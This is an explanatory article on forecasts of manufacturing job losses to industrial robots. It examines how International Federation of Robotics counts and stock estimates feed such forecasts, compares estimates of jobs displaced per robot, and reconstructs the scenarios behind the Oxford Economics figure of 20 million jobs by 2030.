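# Forecasts of job losses to robots based on International Federation of Robotics statistics

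## What the International Federation of Robotics counts, and how counts become job forecasts

Industrial robots weld car bodies, load presses, paint panels and stack pallets, work that people still do in many factories. Since the late 2010s, economists and consultancies have tried to forecast how many jobs will disappear as factories buy more robots. In the best-known forecast, from 2019, the British consultancy Oxford Economics estimated that robots would eliminate up to 20 million manufacturing jobs by 2030. This forecast and several others start from the yearly robot statistics of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's association.

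Reduced to its core, a forecast of this type is a single multiplication:

jobs displaced = additional robots × jobs per robot

The forecast number of jobs displaced is D = ΔR × j, where ΔR is the rise in the number of robots in use between two dates and j is the number of jobs that one more robot displaces. The IFR supplies past values of ΔR and forecasts robot purchases for the next few years; longer-range forecasts require extending the series. Economists estimate j, usually by comparing places or industries that adopted many robots with others that adopted few. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, put it at about 3.3 for the United States as a whole. With that value, a million more robots would mean 3.3 million fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been. If ΔR is a third too high, D will also be a third too high, even if j is correct.

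### How the IFR gets its numbers

The IFR is a non-profit body founded in 1987. It describes its members as national robot associations, academia and robot manufacturers from over twenty countries (IFR, 2025), and in 2026 it said it represented more than 3,000 organisations. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2022), a guide to the IFR database for researchers, reports that the IFR's statistical department is based at the German mechanical engineering association VDMA in Frankfurt and has published yearly figures since 1993.

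Robot makers fill in two questionnaires a year for the IFR. One breaks their installations down by country and application (welding, painting, assembly), the other by country and customer industry. Ten robotics associations, including those of Japan, China and North America, also send in figures, which the IFR uses to check the makers' reports and to fill in for companies that do not report to it directly. Müller (2025) writes in *World Robotics 2025*, the federation's yearbook, that reporting is compulsory for IFR members and voluntary for other suppliers. Müller describes the coverage as almost complete; Acemoglu and Restrepo put it at about 90% of the market.

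The purpose of the IFR's statistics, in Müller's words, is "to provide information on the robotics industry to the robotics industry". Labour economists began using them later, and Jurkat and colleagues warn that economists' needs have always been secondary. The IFR's industry categories reflect these priorities, since they divide car making and electronics, its members' biggest customers, much more finely than other industries.

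The IFR aims to count robots at work in factories, but many suppliers know only when and where they shipped a robot. A large share of robots goes first to system integrators, companies that build them into finished production lines and often export those lines. If a maker ships a robot to an integrator in Germany and it ends up in a Polish factory, the statistics may count it as installed in Germany. This can distort country figures, but it hardly affects world totals, apart from some robots being counted in the wrong year.

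### What counts as an industrial robot

The IFR's definition of an industrial robot largely follows an international standard. The robot must be a manipulator, in practice usually an arm, that runs automatically under a program and moves in at least three axes. It must be reprogrammable, meaning that users can change its motions without altering the hardware, and multipurpose, meaning that they can adapt it to a different application. It can be fixed in place or mounted on a moving platform, and it is normally used for industrial automation.

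A lot of labour-saving machinery fails this test, including looms, conveyors and lifts, which do only one job. The IFR also leaves out automated storage and retrieval systems, and most robots designed for and controlled by one special machine, such as the equipment that places components on circuit boards. Jurkat and colleagues therefore treat the robot count as a proxy for automation in general. That is reasonable as long as robots and other machines spread at similar rates, but the count alone can't establish that they do.

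### Installations, stock and the twelve-year rule

Installations are the new industrial robots that factories put into use in a year. The operational stock is the number in use at the end of the year, and ΔR in the formula is the change in this stock. Robot density is the stock per 10,000 people employed in manufacturing.

The stock of robots is an estimate rather than a direct count. Japan's association reports a figure for Japan. For every other country, the IFR adds up the past twelve years of installations, assuming that each robot leaves service after twelve years. Müller acknowledges that this method is rough. A pilot study with major manufacturers in 2000 suggested an average life closer to 15 years, while low-cost robots probably last less than five. Tax rules in Germany and the United States let owners write robots off over five or six years, but Müller thinks these periods understate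 robots' working lives because owners can refurbish them.

To see why the assumption matters, suppose a country's factories install 100 robots in the first year and 10 more each year than the year before, so they install 250 in year 16.

| Assumed service life | Stock after year 15 | Stock after year 16 | Additional robots | Jobs displaced at 3.3 per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1,100 | 1,150 | 50 | 165 |
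| 12 years | 2,220 | 2,340 | 120 | 396 |
| 15 years | 2,550 | 2,700 | 150 | 495 |

The factories bought the same 250 robots in every row. Real data show a similar spread in the size of the stock. According to the regional figures in Müller, factories worldwide installed about 2.5 million robots from 2020 to 2024, so a five-year life would give a 2024 stock of about 2.5 million, compared with the IFR's figure of 4.66 million.

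Economists more often assume that capital wears out gradually. They calculate the stock as R(t) = (1 − δ) × R(t−1) + I(t), where R(t) is the stock at the end of year t, I(t) is that year's installations and δ is the share of the previous year's stock that wears out. Jurkat and colleagues tried values of 5%, 10% and 15% for δ and found that 5% tracks the IFR's stock most closely. The higher rates produce a smaller estimated stock from the same installations.

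The error in a job forecast is probably smaller than the table suggests, because economists estimate j from the same kind of data. If the number of robots rose by less than the IFR's figures show, each robot must have displaced more jobs to produce the losses that economists measured, so the two errors partly cancel. They cancel fully only if the IFR's stock figures misstate the rise by the same proportion in the forecast period as in the period used to estimate j. The recent spread of cheap, short-lived robots makes that doubtful.

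### The figures for 2025

The IFR published World Robotics 2026 on 24 September 2026. Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 during the year, 354,000 of them in China. The United States came second with almost 38,500. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, puts installations worldwide in 2025 at 603,000, up from 254,000 in 2015.

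The IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. It bases these forecasts on economic conditions, technical progress and the opinions of leading robot makers, large users and national associations. People who sell robots may be optimistic about robot sales, and Popa notes that the IFR's president, Jane Heffner, is also a vice president at the robot maker Teradyne Robotics. The IFR's last forecast was too low, however. In 2025 it expected 575,000 installations for that year, 28,000 fewer than factories made, though one year is weak evidence of bias in either direction.

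The figure of 806,000 invites a mistake. It is a number of installations, and under the twelve-year rule the stock grows only by the difference between this year's installations and those of twelve years before:

ΔR(t) = I(t) − I(t−12)

The stock of robots grew 9% in 2025, from 4.66 million, an increase of about 420,000. Since 603,000 new robots were installed that year, roughly 180,000 of them only made up for old ones leaving the stock. In 2029, the robots installed in 2017, about 390,000, will leave the stock. If the IFR's forecast is right, installations that year will be a third higher than in 2025, but the stock will grow by a little over 410,000, about as much as in 2025. A forecaster who used installations in the formula instead of the change in stock would nearly double the predicted job losses for 2029.

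### How China lost two thirds of its robot density

Robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, is the IFR statistic that newspapers and governments like best, because it lets them rank countries. It is also the one with the worst error. World Robotics 2025 put China's density for 2024 at 567, the third highest in the world behind South Korea and Singapore, as Müller reports. In April 2026, IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* put it at 166 for the same year, which ranked China 22nd.

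China's robot density fell from 567 to 166 because the employment figure used to calculate it rose. The robot stock was still about 2 million (2,027,190 in the yearbook). Density is d = 10,000 × R / L, where R is the robot stock and L is manufacturing employment, so L can be calculated from R and d. A density of 567 implies 35.8 million manufacturing workers, while 166 implies about 122 million, or 3.4 times as many.

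In November 2024, the federation's then president explicitly used the lower figure, putting China's manufacturing workforce at "around 37 million people" in IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*. The figure probably came from a line in China's statistical yearbook for "urban non-private units", according to *China's Robot Density is Overstated* by the Substack writer ameliakmichael. Those units had 35.8 million manufacturing employees in 2023. The category is left over from the planned economy and excludes private companies, where most Chinese factory workers now work. China's 2023 census counted 105 million manufacturing employees and a further 18 million self-employed workers.

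Those two groups add up to 123 million, so the IFR now seems to include both, though in its release it mentions only updated labour market data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. The Substack post had estimated a density of 167, and its author later noted that this was close to the new official figure of 166. The match is partly luck, because the 167 is for 2023, when China had fewer robots, and leaves out the self-employed.

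China is so large that the revision to its figure also lowered the averages. Asia's density for 2024 fell from 204 to 131 robots per 10,000 employees and the world's from 177 to 132, while the figures for South Korea, Germany and Japan did not change. The revision also invalidates older rankings, including the IFR finding repeated in ITIF's *China surpassed the United States in industrial robot density in 2021* (2023). China's density had been rising for years and was still only 166 in 2024, against 307 in the United States. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) quotes Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International, who wrote, "There has been a change, a correction, a re-assessment."

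None of this affects a job forecast that multiplies a number of robots by jobs per robot, because L isn't in the calculation, but it does matter when a forecaster uses robots per worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo also state their result in that form, estimating that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment-to-population ratio, the share of the population with a job, by about 0.2 percentage points. Their American estimate is unaffected because they took employment from other sources. But if a forecaster applied an effect of this form to Chinese manufacturing and expected 250,000 more robots there, the increase would be 7 robots per thousand workers with the old workforce figure and 2 with the new one. The predicted percentage loss of jobs would shrink in the same proportion.

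Forecasts that assume countries catch up with one another change even more, and in the opposite direction. At the old density of 567, China had already overtaken Germany, at 449, so a forecaster using that figure would have concluded that China had hardly any room left for more robots. At the new density of 166, China would need about 5.5 million robots to match Germany's density, more than the whole world has today, though it may never get there.

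### What the counts leave out

Software is the largest omission. The definition requires a manipulator, so a program that answers customers' calls or processes invoices adds nothing to R, however much work it takes over. The formula therefore doesn't cover office automation, even if it is accurate for robots.

The IFR also counts every robot as one unit, whether it is a heavy welding arm or a small machine for light assembly, and whether it dates from 1993 or 2019. Jurkat and colleagues point out that if robots have improved, a count adjusted for quality would grow faster than the IFR's. Many recent robots are also smaller and cheaper than their predecessors, which makes the comparison harder. This is a problem for job forecasts because j is estimated from past robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo's main estimates cover the years up to 2007, and a robot installed in 2029 may displace more or fewer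 workers than the robots of that period did.

Robots with no known industry made up 14% of installations in 2024. Some suppliers do not know where their robots end up. In other cases the IFR knows but withholds the figure. To protect companies' confidential data, it publishes no figure based on fewer than four non-zero reports, and moves those robots into an "unspecified" class. A zero for metal casting in a small country may therefore leave out a few hundred robots. This does not affect world totals, but it can affect estimates of j, because economists need to know which industries adopted robots to work out which towns were exposed to them. About 30% of the robots in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data had no industry, and they divided these among industries in the same proportions as the rest. That is a sensible guess, but it would mislead if the unclassified robots cluster in particular industries.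 For the United States, the IFR has no industry breakdown before 2004.

Robots that a company builds for its own factories never reach the open market, and the IFR misses them.

The IFR reports service robots in a separate yearbook. These include the wheeled machines that carry goods around warehouses, hospitals and even factories. If such a machine has a robot arm, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to an IFR release published by LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). About 117,500 were for transport and logistics, and about 7,000 were full-size humanoids, which the IFR now covers in a separate survey. A warehouse that uses mobile robots to carry goods can therefore cut jobs without adding to ΔR.

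## Estimates of how many jobs each robot displaces

Robot makers can report how many robots they ship, but economists have to estimate how many jobs each robot displaces by comparing actual employment with what it would have been without the additional robots. Their estimates range from six jobs lost per robot to none, and a few studies find gains. Much of the disagreement comes from whether the studies compare towns, industries or firms.

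### Displacement and productivity effects

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, making a product takes many tasks. Robots can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. When robots become able to do another task and cost less than workers, firms switch to robots and demand for labour falls, which is called the displacement effect. The productivity effect raises demand for labour, because production gets cheaper, customers buy more, and firms need more people for the tasks that robots still can't do. Some of the extra hiring happens in other industries, where customers spend what they have saved.

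Suppose a factory employs 100 people and robots take over the work of ten. If lower prices raise output by 5%, the remaining work needs 94.5 people instead of 90, so the factory loses 5.5 jobs rather than ten. Output would have to grow by just over 11% to bring employment back to 100. In the model, the net effect on jobs depends heavily on how much money the robots save, because a robot that is barely cheaper than the workers displaces as many of them as a very cheap one but hardly lowers prices. In theory, an additional robot could therefore either destroy or create jobs on balance.

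### From industries to towns

No statistics exist on how many robots each American town has. Acemoglu and Restrepo get round this by combining what each town's people work at with how fast robots spread through each industry. They divide the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are clusters of counties that roughly form one local labour market. Each zone's exposure to robots is

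E(c) = Σ s(c,i) × r(i)

where s(c,i) is industry i's share of employment in zone c, r(i) is the rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry, and Σ means adding up over all industries. The rise is

r(i) = (ΔR(i) − g(i) × R(i)) / L(i)

Here R(i) is the industry's robot stock at the start, ΔR(i) the increase in that stock, g(i) the growth of its output and L(i) its workforce in thousands. The subtraction removes robots that an industry bought only because it was growing. This adjustment has little effect, since most industries had few robots in 1993.

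Suppose robots per thousand workers rise by 20 in car making, by 1 in textiles and not at all in other industries. A town where 10% of workers make cars has an exposure of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and a town where 10% work in textiles has an exposure of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If the employment-to-population ratio then falls by 0.74 percentage points more in the car town, each extra robot per thousand workers goes with a fall of 0.74 / (2 − 0.1) = 0.39 points. Acemoglu and Restrepo make this comparison across all 722 commuting zones at once, allowing for differences in age, education, the share of manufacturing, routine work and competition from Chinese imports.

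Something else could drive both robot adoption and job losses. Strong unions might push up wages in American car plants, for example, and a recession in Detroit would change both how many robots its factories buy and how many people they employ. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore use robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden to predict adoption in the same American industries. These countries were ahead of the United States in adopting robots, so the spread of robots through an industry there probably reflects what the technology could do and has little to do with American wages or local slumps. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its experience might not be relevant. They also used each zone's industries as they stood in 1970, before robots could have influenced them.

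This doesn't rule out a shock that hit the same industries on both sides of the Atlantic, but there is decent evidence against one. Zones with high exposure after 1990 had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, and output grew in the industries that adopted the most robots, which would be unlikely if those industries were simply in decline. A second concern is that car making explains 67% of the variation in exposure between zones, so the result might reflect something particular to places that make cars. When Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects of car industry robots and other robots separately, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment ratio by 0.46 points for car industry robots and 0.37 points for all others, a difference well within the margin of error.

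### Six jobs locally, 3.3 nationally

For 1990 to 2007, the estimate is that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of residents with jobs by 0.39 percentage points, the figure used in the example, with a standard error of 0.09. It also lowered wages by 0.77%. Since not everyone works, one robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand residents. Dividing 0.0039 by 0.0006 gives roughly six jobs lost per robot.

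Only about a third of the local job loss was in manufacturing. The rest was in construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. So perhaps two of the six jobs were factory jobs, and that is the number to compare with Oxford Economics' figure of 1.6, which covers only manufacturing.

The estimate of six jobs lost per robot comes from comparing places, so it leaves out any effect that robots have on all places alike. For example, cheaper cars from Michigan benefit buyers in Nebraska, and the profits from robots may go to owners anywhere. To include these gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo use their model and assume, among other things, that robots cut costs by about 30% and that each does the work of three people. They then estimate a national effect of 0.2 percentage points, or 400,000 jobs lost to 120,000 additional robots, which is 3.3 jobs per robot. Changing the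 assumptions within reasonable limits made little difference, but they still advise more caution with this figure than with the local one, because it depends on the model being right as well as on the local data.

They also ran the calculation over a longer period, and the results were lower:

| Period | Additional US robots | Jobs per robot, local | Jobs per robot, national |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | 120,000 | about 6 | 3.3 |
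| 1990–2014 | 180,000 | about 4 | 2.3 |

The last figure follows from their estimate of 420,000 jobs lost nationally by 2014. Their suggested explanation is that wages in the affected zones kept falling, which brought back some employment. If so, j shrinks over time. A forecaster who multiplies by 3.3 is using the higher of the paper's two national estimates.

### The projection to 2025

Acemoglu and Restrepo end with a projection based on two scenarios for robot adoption that the Boston Consulting Group published in 2015. In the aggressive scenario, the world's robot stock quadruples by 2025, which they convert into 5.25 more robots per thousand American workers. If each additional robot per thousand workers lowers the employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points, the ratio would fall by about 1 point. Wage growth would fall by 2 points. In the cautious scenario, the stock grows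 a little less than threefold and the employment ratio would fall by 0.6 points.

In their 2017 working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment-to-population ratio by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, this meant that each robot displaced 3 to 5.6 jobs, and that the ratio would fall by 0.94 to 1.76 points by 2025 if the stock of robots quadrupled. The published version's estimate is near the bottom of the working paper's range.

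The paper's projected increase in robots was far too high. Its aggressive scenario assumed 5.25 more robots per thousand workers. The paper counts one robot per thousand workers as 120,000 robots, which makes the increase 630,000. With 150 million workers, closer to the real workforce in 2015, it would be almost 800,000. But the entire American stock in 2024 was about 390,000, or 8.4% of the world's 4.66 million. The paper's figures imply a stock of roughly 230,000 in 2014, so the increase over the following decade was something like 160,000, a quarter of the lower projection. Even the cautious scenario required about 360,000 more robots. At 3.3 jobs per robot, the actual increase would have displaced about 530,000 jobs, not the two million or more that the aggressive scenario implies.

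The mistake seems to have been in the step from the world to the United States. The number 5.25 is exactly three times 1.75, so Acemoglu and Restrepo apparently assumed that the American stock of robots would quadruple along with the world stock. The world stock did more than triple between 2013 and 2025, but much of that growth was in China. None of this shows whether 3.3 was right.

### Industries and countries instead of towns

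Comparisons of whole industries give quite different answers. The best known, *Robots at Work* (2018) by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, used IFR data on 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 to compare the rise in robots per hour worked in each industry with changes in productivity and employment. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to *The contribution of robots to productivity and GDP growth in advanced economies* by Cette, Spiezia and Nobile. Graetz and Michaels found no effect on total employment, but a small effect on the employment of low-skilled workers.

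One reason for the difference is that an industry's employment figures don't count workers at the shops and builders that lose business when a factory cuts jobs. This can't explain all of it, because Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that American industries that adopted more robots lost jobs relative to the rest. The choice of countries probably matters too, although Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler (2018) also found large local losses when they compared local labour markets in the European Union.

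*The Impact of Robots* (2026), a position paper by the International Federation of Robotics, reports that studies of Germany find new service jobs often make up for losses in manufacturing. In the United States, by contrast, local services shrank too. The German findings would mean that j is positive for German factories but close to zero for the German economy as a whole, so a forecaster has to say which j a forecast uses.

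Kapetaniou and Pissarides, in *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment* (2024), suggest that the effect of robots on employment may differ between countries because of their capacity for innovation, which the study measured using surveys of business executives. They studied seven manufacturing industries in thirteen countries from 2006 to 2016. A 10% rise in robots per hour worked was associated with about 2% more hours of work in American and German manufacturing. For Italy, which scored lowest on innovation, the estimate was slightly negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The contrast was sharpest in electronics, where robots reduced hours in Italy and Spain and raised them in Germany and the United States. In car making and other transport equipment, hours rose little or not at all, even in the innovative countries.

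Kapetaniou and Pissarides argue that countries with good engineers and research institutes get more out of the same robots, undercut foreign competitors and export more. I find this plausible as an account of national differences, but the results are hard to use in a world forecast because some of the hours that German factories gain through exports are hours that factories elsewhere lose. Kapetaniou and Pissarides also could not get their main check for reverse causation to work while controlling for lasting differences between industries, so part of the positive effect may only reflect that some large industries happen to use many robots.

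Robots can also affect employment at the suppliers and customers of the industries that use them. In *Robotization, employment and industrial growth*, a working paper for the UN's industrial development agency, Ghodsi, Reiter and colleagues (2019) estimated how employment in each industry responded to its own robots, its suppliers' robots and its customers' robots, at home and abroad. Their data covered 41 countries from 2000 to 2014. Growth in the robot stock directly added 0.14% a year to employment. Robots at domestic customers reduced it by 0.30% a year, possibly because automated factories need fewer inputs or take over work that suppliers used to do. Together, all the channels added 0.3% a year.

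That total is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and it becomes a loss of 0.16% if one counts only the two channels that are significant by themselves. Ghodsi and colleagues also lack an equivalent of the European data that Acemoglu and Restrepo used to isolate the effect of technology. Industries buy robots when business is good, which is also when they hire, so some of the gain may not be due to robots. Most of the gain comes from emerging economies, but according to Kapetaniou and Pissarides, Carbonero, Ernst and Weber (2018) found larger job losses in emerging countries than in rich ones.

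### Firms that buy robots tend to grow

Studies of individual firms are the most favourable to robots. Koch and co-authors found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots created more jobs than those that didn't, as Ghodsi and colleagues report. Employment also rose at French firms after they automated, including among low-skilled industrial workers, in research by Aghion and co-authors that Cette and colleagues cite. A Danish study from 2026 found that adopters tend to become larger and more productive, and German plants hired 24% more new people in the year they adopted robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics. (Hiring is not the same as net growth, since people also leave.)

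These results are consistent with an overall loss of jobs, because a firm can grow at its rivals' expense. Suppose a plant buys ten robots, cuts its prices and takes on 20 people, while its competitors lose orders and let 50 go. A study of the plant alone would find two jobs gained per robot, but the industry has lost three per robot. Acemoglu and co-authors found a similar pattern in the Netherlands, where hours rose at firms that adopted robots and fell at their competitors. For France, Brown's *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs* reports that adopters did well while employment across the industry declined. A firm-level estimate therefore can't serve as j in a national forecast.

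Recent work on productivity gives another reason to doubt the older estimates. Almeida and Sequeira (2024) extended Graetz and Michaels's data to 2017 and found that the productivity effect of robots had more than halved from the first decade to the second, as Cette and colleagues note. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, productivity gains offset displacement. If newer robots save less money but replace as many people, each one eliminates more jobs than a 1990s robot did. But newer robots may also replace fewer people, so the number of jobs lost per robot could have risen or fallen.

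### The robot industry's objections

The IFR, an association of robot makers, has disputed the American estimates. It has an obvious interest in doing so, which is a reason to check its arguments on their merits.

In May 2020 the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) replied to Acemoglu's research with figures from the American car industry, the largest user of robots. Employment there rose by 22% between 2013 and 2018, from 824,400 to 1,005,000, while the world's robot stock grew by about 65%. The IFR said these figures contradicted his conclusions.

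The rise in car industry employment doesn't disprove Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate, because they estimated how many more jobs there would have been without the robots. If car makers added 50,000 robots in the five years the IFR cited, and each displaced 3.3 jobs, all in the car industry, employment would have grown by about 346,000 without the robots instead of 181,000 with them. The IFR would have reported the same figures. The industry was also recovering from the Great Recession, whose effects Acemoglu and Restrepo had tried to avoid by ending their main period in 2007. The IFR would have had a better case if it had argued that estimates from 1990 to 2007 may not hold for later years, since the paper's own estimates are lower when the data extend to 2014.

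The International Federation of Robotics goes further in its position paper of August 2026, claiming that automation brought a net increase of over 10 million jobs in the EU between 1999 and 2010. The claim is about automation, not robots specifically. Acemoglu and Restrepo list its source, *Racing With or Against the Machine?* (2016), with research on technology and employment in general, separately from the work on robots. The number is also too large for robots to be the main cause. Western Europe gained 1.6 robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In a workforce of 200 million that would be 320,000 robots, and each would have had to create about 30 jobs to account for the increase.

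The IFR also complains that forecasts tend to ignore new jobs and to assume that firms will automate whatever they technically can. This is a fair criticism of studies that identify which occupations a machine could do. It applies much less to Acemoglu and Restrepo, who started from robots that factories had installed and whose local estimate already includes any jobs those robots created nearby. The IFR's position is closer to the critics' in the position paper than in the 2020 reply on two points. It calls the American findings "more mixed" and accepts that robots could reduce wages and employment at rival firms that don't adopt them.

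## The Oxford Economics forecast of 20 million jobs by 2030

Oxford Economics' *How Robots Change the World* (June 2019) made its own estimate of manufacturing jobs lost per robot, 1.6. That figure is modest, and the forecast is large because of the number of robots. The world had 2.25 million robots at the time, and the report projected up to 20 million by 2030, including 14 million in China. Its online summary gives a loss of up to 20 million manufacturing jobs. The robot and job totals almost certainly come from different scenarios, although they look like parts of one calculation.

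### The estimate of 1.6 jobs per robot

Oxford Economics based its estimate on a statistical study of major economies, according to Prolific London. The study found that each industrial robot added since 2004 had displaced an average of 1.6 manufacturing workers. Dent-Spargo (2019) reports in *Automation and inequality* that the figure is only 1.3 in a robot's first year, because companies need time to work out how best to use it.

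The online summary doesn't give the regression equation, so readers can't tell from it how Oxford dealt with reverse causation, which Acemoglu and Restrepo addressed with European data. It doesn't list the countries either, though Oxford describes a prize-winning essay based on the research as covering "a range of advanced economies". The choice of countries matters because Oxford expected about 60% of the job losses to happen in China.

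An estimate of 1.6 factory jobs lost per robot is plausible. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites research that found each robot eliminated roughly two manufacturing jobs. But it also cites Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), who found that cheaper robots raised employment in the industries that adopted them.

Oxford then estimated that robots had displaced 1.7 million jobs since 2000, including 550,000 in China, around 400,000 in Europe and 260,000 in the United States, as Prolific London reports. At 1.6 jobs per robot, that corresponds to about 1.06 million additional robots. But Oxford also wrote that the world's stock of robots had tripled to 2.25 million in two decades, an increase of 1.5 million. The two figures probably differ because the job estimates end earlier. Supply Chain Dive gives 2016 as the final year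 for the Chinese estimate, and if the others also end in 2016, they leave out the newest robots.

This method fits Japan poorly. Japan's robot stock fell by 100,000 after 2000 as manufacturers moved production abroad, according to Dent-Spargo. Multiplying that fall by 1.6 would imply 160,000 extra jobs in Japan, but moving a factory to China moves its jobs as well as its robots.

### Which scenario each headline figure belongs to

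If the stock of robots grows from 2.25 million to 20 million, and each additional robot displaces 1.6 jobs, the loss is

(20 million − 2.25 million) × 1.6 = 28.4 million jobs

This is far more than the 20 million in the headlines but close to the 30 million that RealClearPolicy's *Automation, Jobs and Productivity* (2019) attributes to the report's "high-investment scenario". A loss of 20 million jobs would require only 12.5 million additional robots, which would bring the stock to 14.75 million in 2030.

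Oxford Economics expected China to have "close to eight million" robots by 2030 if investment kept growing on its current trajectory, according to an excerpt from its report in Asian Robotics Review's *Three Trends in Global Robotics*. China then had 450,000 robots, about a fifth of the world's total, so it would add roughly 7.5 million. At 1.6 jobs each, the added robots would displace 12 million workers, which matches the Chinese loss given in AIwire's *Robots Take Aim at Low Wage Workers* (2019). If China instead had 14 million robots by 2030, it alone would lose almost 22 million jobs, more than Oxford forecast for the whole world.

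| | Lower scenario | Higher scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in China, 2030 | close to 8 million | up to 14 million |
| Robots worldwide, 2030 | 14.75 million (calculated) | up to 20 million |
| Additional robots worldwide | 12.5 million (calculated) | 17.75 million (calculated) |
| Manufacturing jobs displaced | up to 20 million | 28.4 million (calculated); 30 million (reported) |

Oxford's wording makes the two scenarios hard to tell apart. Its summary introduces the 20 million robots with the phrase "trends suggest". Supply Chain Digest's *Oxford Economics Says Robots Benefits will Outweigh Cons* (2019) quotes the report on 14 million robots in China "if this trajectory of investment continues", almost the same condition that Oxford attached to eight million. The online summary doesn't define the scenarios, so the table is partly a reconstruction, but it fits Dent-Spargo's account, in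 which the current level of investment leads to the loss of almost 20 million jobs. If the table is right, 20 million jobs was Oxford's central forecast and 20 million robots was its upper one. In that case, putting "up to" before the job figure is misleading, because the report had a scenario with a much larger loss.

Besides the 12 million in China, AIwire reports losses of nearly 2 million jobs in the European Union and about 1.7 million in the United States. That leaves a little over 4 million for the rest of the world.

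The forecast loss is about twelve times the loss Oxford estimated for the years since 2000. Because Oxford's multiplier seems to be 1.6 for both figures, the whole increase comes from the projected number of robots.

### What "8.5% smaller" means

Oxford also expressed the loss as a percentage. IndustryWeek's *Robots May Displace 20 Million Manufacturing Jobs by 2030* correctly explains that manufacturing would be 8.5% smaller in 2030 than "if robots were not remaking the market". The comparison is with a 2030 without the additional robots, not with 2019.

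Dividing 20 million by 0.085 gives about 235 million manufacturing jobs in 2030 without more robots, which leaves about 215 million after the losses. Whether that is fewer than today depends on how employment would have changed otherwise. Suppose a country has 100,000 factory workers and would have had 110,000 in 2030 without more robots. A loss of 8.5% would leave it with 100,650, still slightly more than today. Counting factory workers in 2030 would therefore not be enough to test Oxford's forecast.

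### Poorer regions lose more jobs per robot

Each additional robot displaced 1.6 manufacturing jobs on average, but the effect varied widely within countries, from 1.3 jobs in higher-income regions to 2.2 in lower-income ones. If these two groups cover all the robots, the average implies that about a third were in lower-income regions.

Oxford Economics attributes the difference between regions to skill. In the poorer regions of the United Kingdom, about 33% of manufacturing workers were machine operatives or worked in elementary occupations, compared with 22% in richer regions, according to the labour force data that Dent-Spargo cites. These jobs tend to be repetitive, which makes them easier to automate. Poorer regions had also attracted factories by offering cheap labour for low-skilled work, so they had more of the jobs that robots do well.

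The gains from robots don't make up for the job losses in factory towns, because those towns bear the losses while households everywhere can buy the cheaper goods.

Oxford Economics built a Robot Vulnerability Index to show which regions were most at risk in seven countries: the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea and Australia (Vision Systems Design, *Oxford Economics study on robotics and industrial automation*, 2019). The index takes into account how much a region depends on manufacturing jobs, how far its factories already use robots and how productive their workers are. Oregon and Louisiana had the highest scores of any American state, 0.58, and Texas had 0.50, according to InnovationMap. Cumbria in England and Franche-Comté in France were also among the most vulnerable regions. London and Paris scored low, as did Munich and Toulouse, which have plenty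 of industry but also much highly skilled work.

The scores rank regions and don't predict a number of lost jobs. A high score also doesn't mean that manufacturing is already shrinking. Harris County in Texas, which includes most of Houston, gained 11,592 manufacturing jobs between December 2016 and December 2018, more than any other county in the United States.

### The GDP gain and the advice to governments

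Oxford Economics didn't expect robots to cause mass unemployment. It wrote that they create jobs "at a rate comparable to the pace of job destruction", mostly outside the factories where jobs are lost. The 20 million figure therefore covers jobs lost in manufacturing and doesn't subtract those gained elsewhere.

The evidence for those gains is a second estimate, that a 1% rise in robots per manufacturing worker raised output per worker across the whole economy by 0.1%. Oxford put this estimate into its Global Economic Model, a computer model of the world economy. It calculated that if robot installations were 30% above its baseline forecast by 2030, world GDP that year would be 5.3%, or $4.9 trillion, higher.

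This gain seems large for 30% more robots. The 0.1% rule alone gives about 3%, so the rest must come from other parts of the model, perhaps from additional investment and spending. The $4.9 trillion is the extra gain from installing robots faster than in the baseline, not the total gain that would accompany 20 million lost jobs. A stock 30% larger than 14.75 million would be 19.2 million, which suggests that the faster scenario may be the one with up to 20 million robots. This is a guess, and the Chinese figures differ by much more than 30%. If the guess is right, the extra GDP would come with about 7 million more displaced jobs.

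Two years later, Oxford Economics' *Don’t fear the robots—but do prepare for them* (2021) repeated that automation would create more jobs than it destroyed. It also described a less favourable scenario in which robots spread through services as they had through manufacturing, and output rises but real wages fall and more of the income goes to the owners of capital. Oxford Economics called this unlikely because technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed. That is a weak reason, because the dispute is about whether this pattern will continue.

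For its 2019 report, Oxford Economics followed the careers of more than 35,000 Americans and found that over half of those who left production jobs had moved into transport, construction and maintenance, or office and administrative work. Logistics Manager's *Robot rate of adoption accelerates* reports that these occupations were among the most vulnerable to automation over the following decade.

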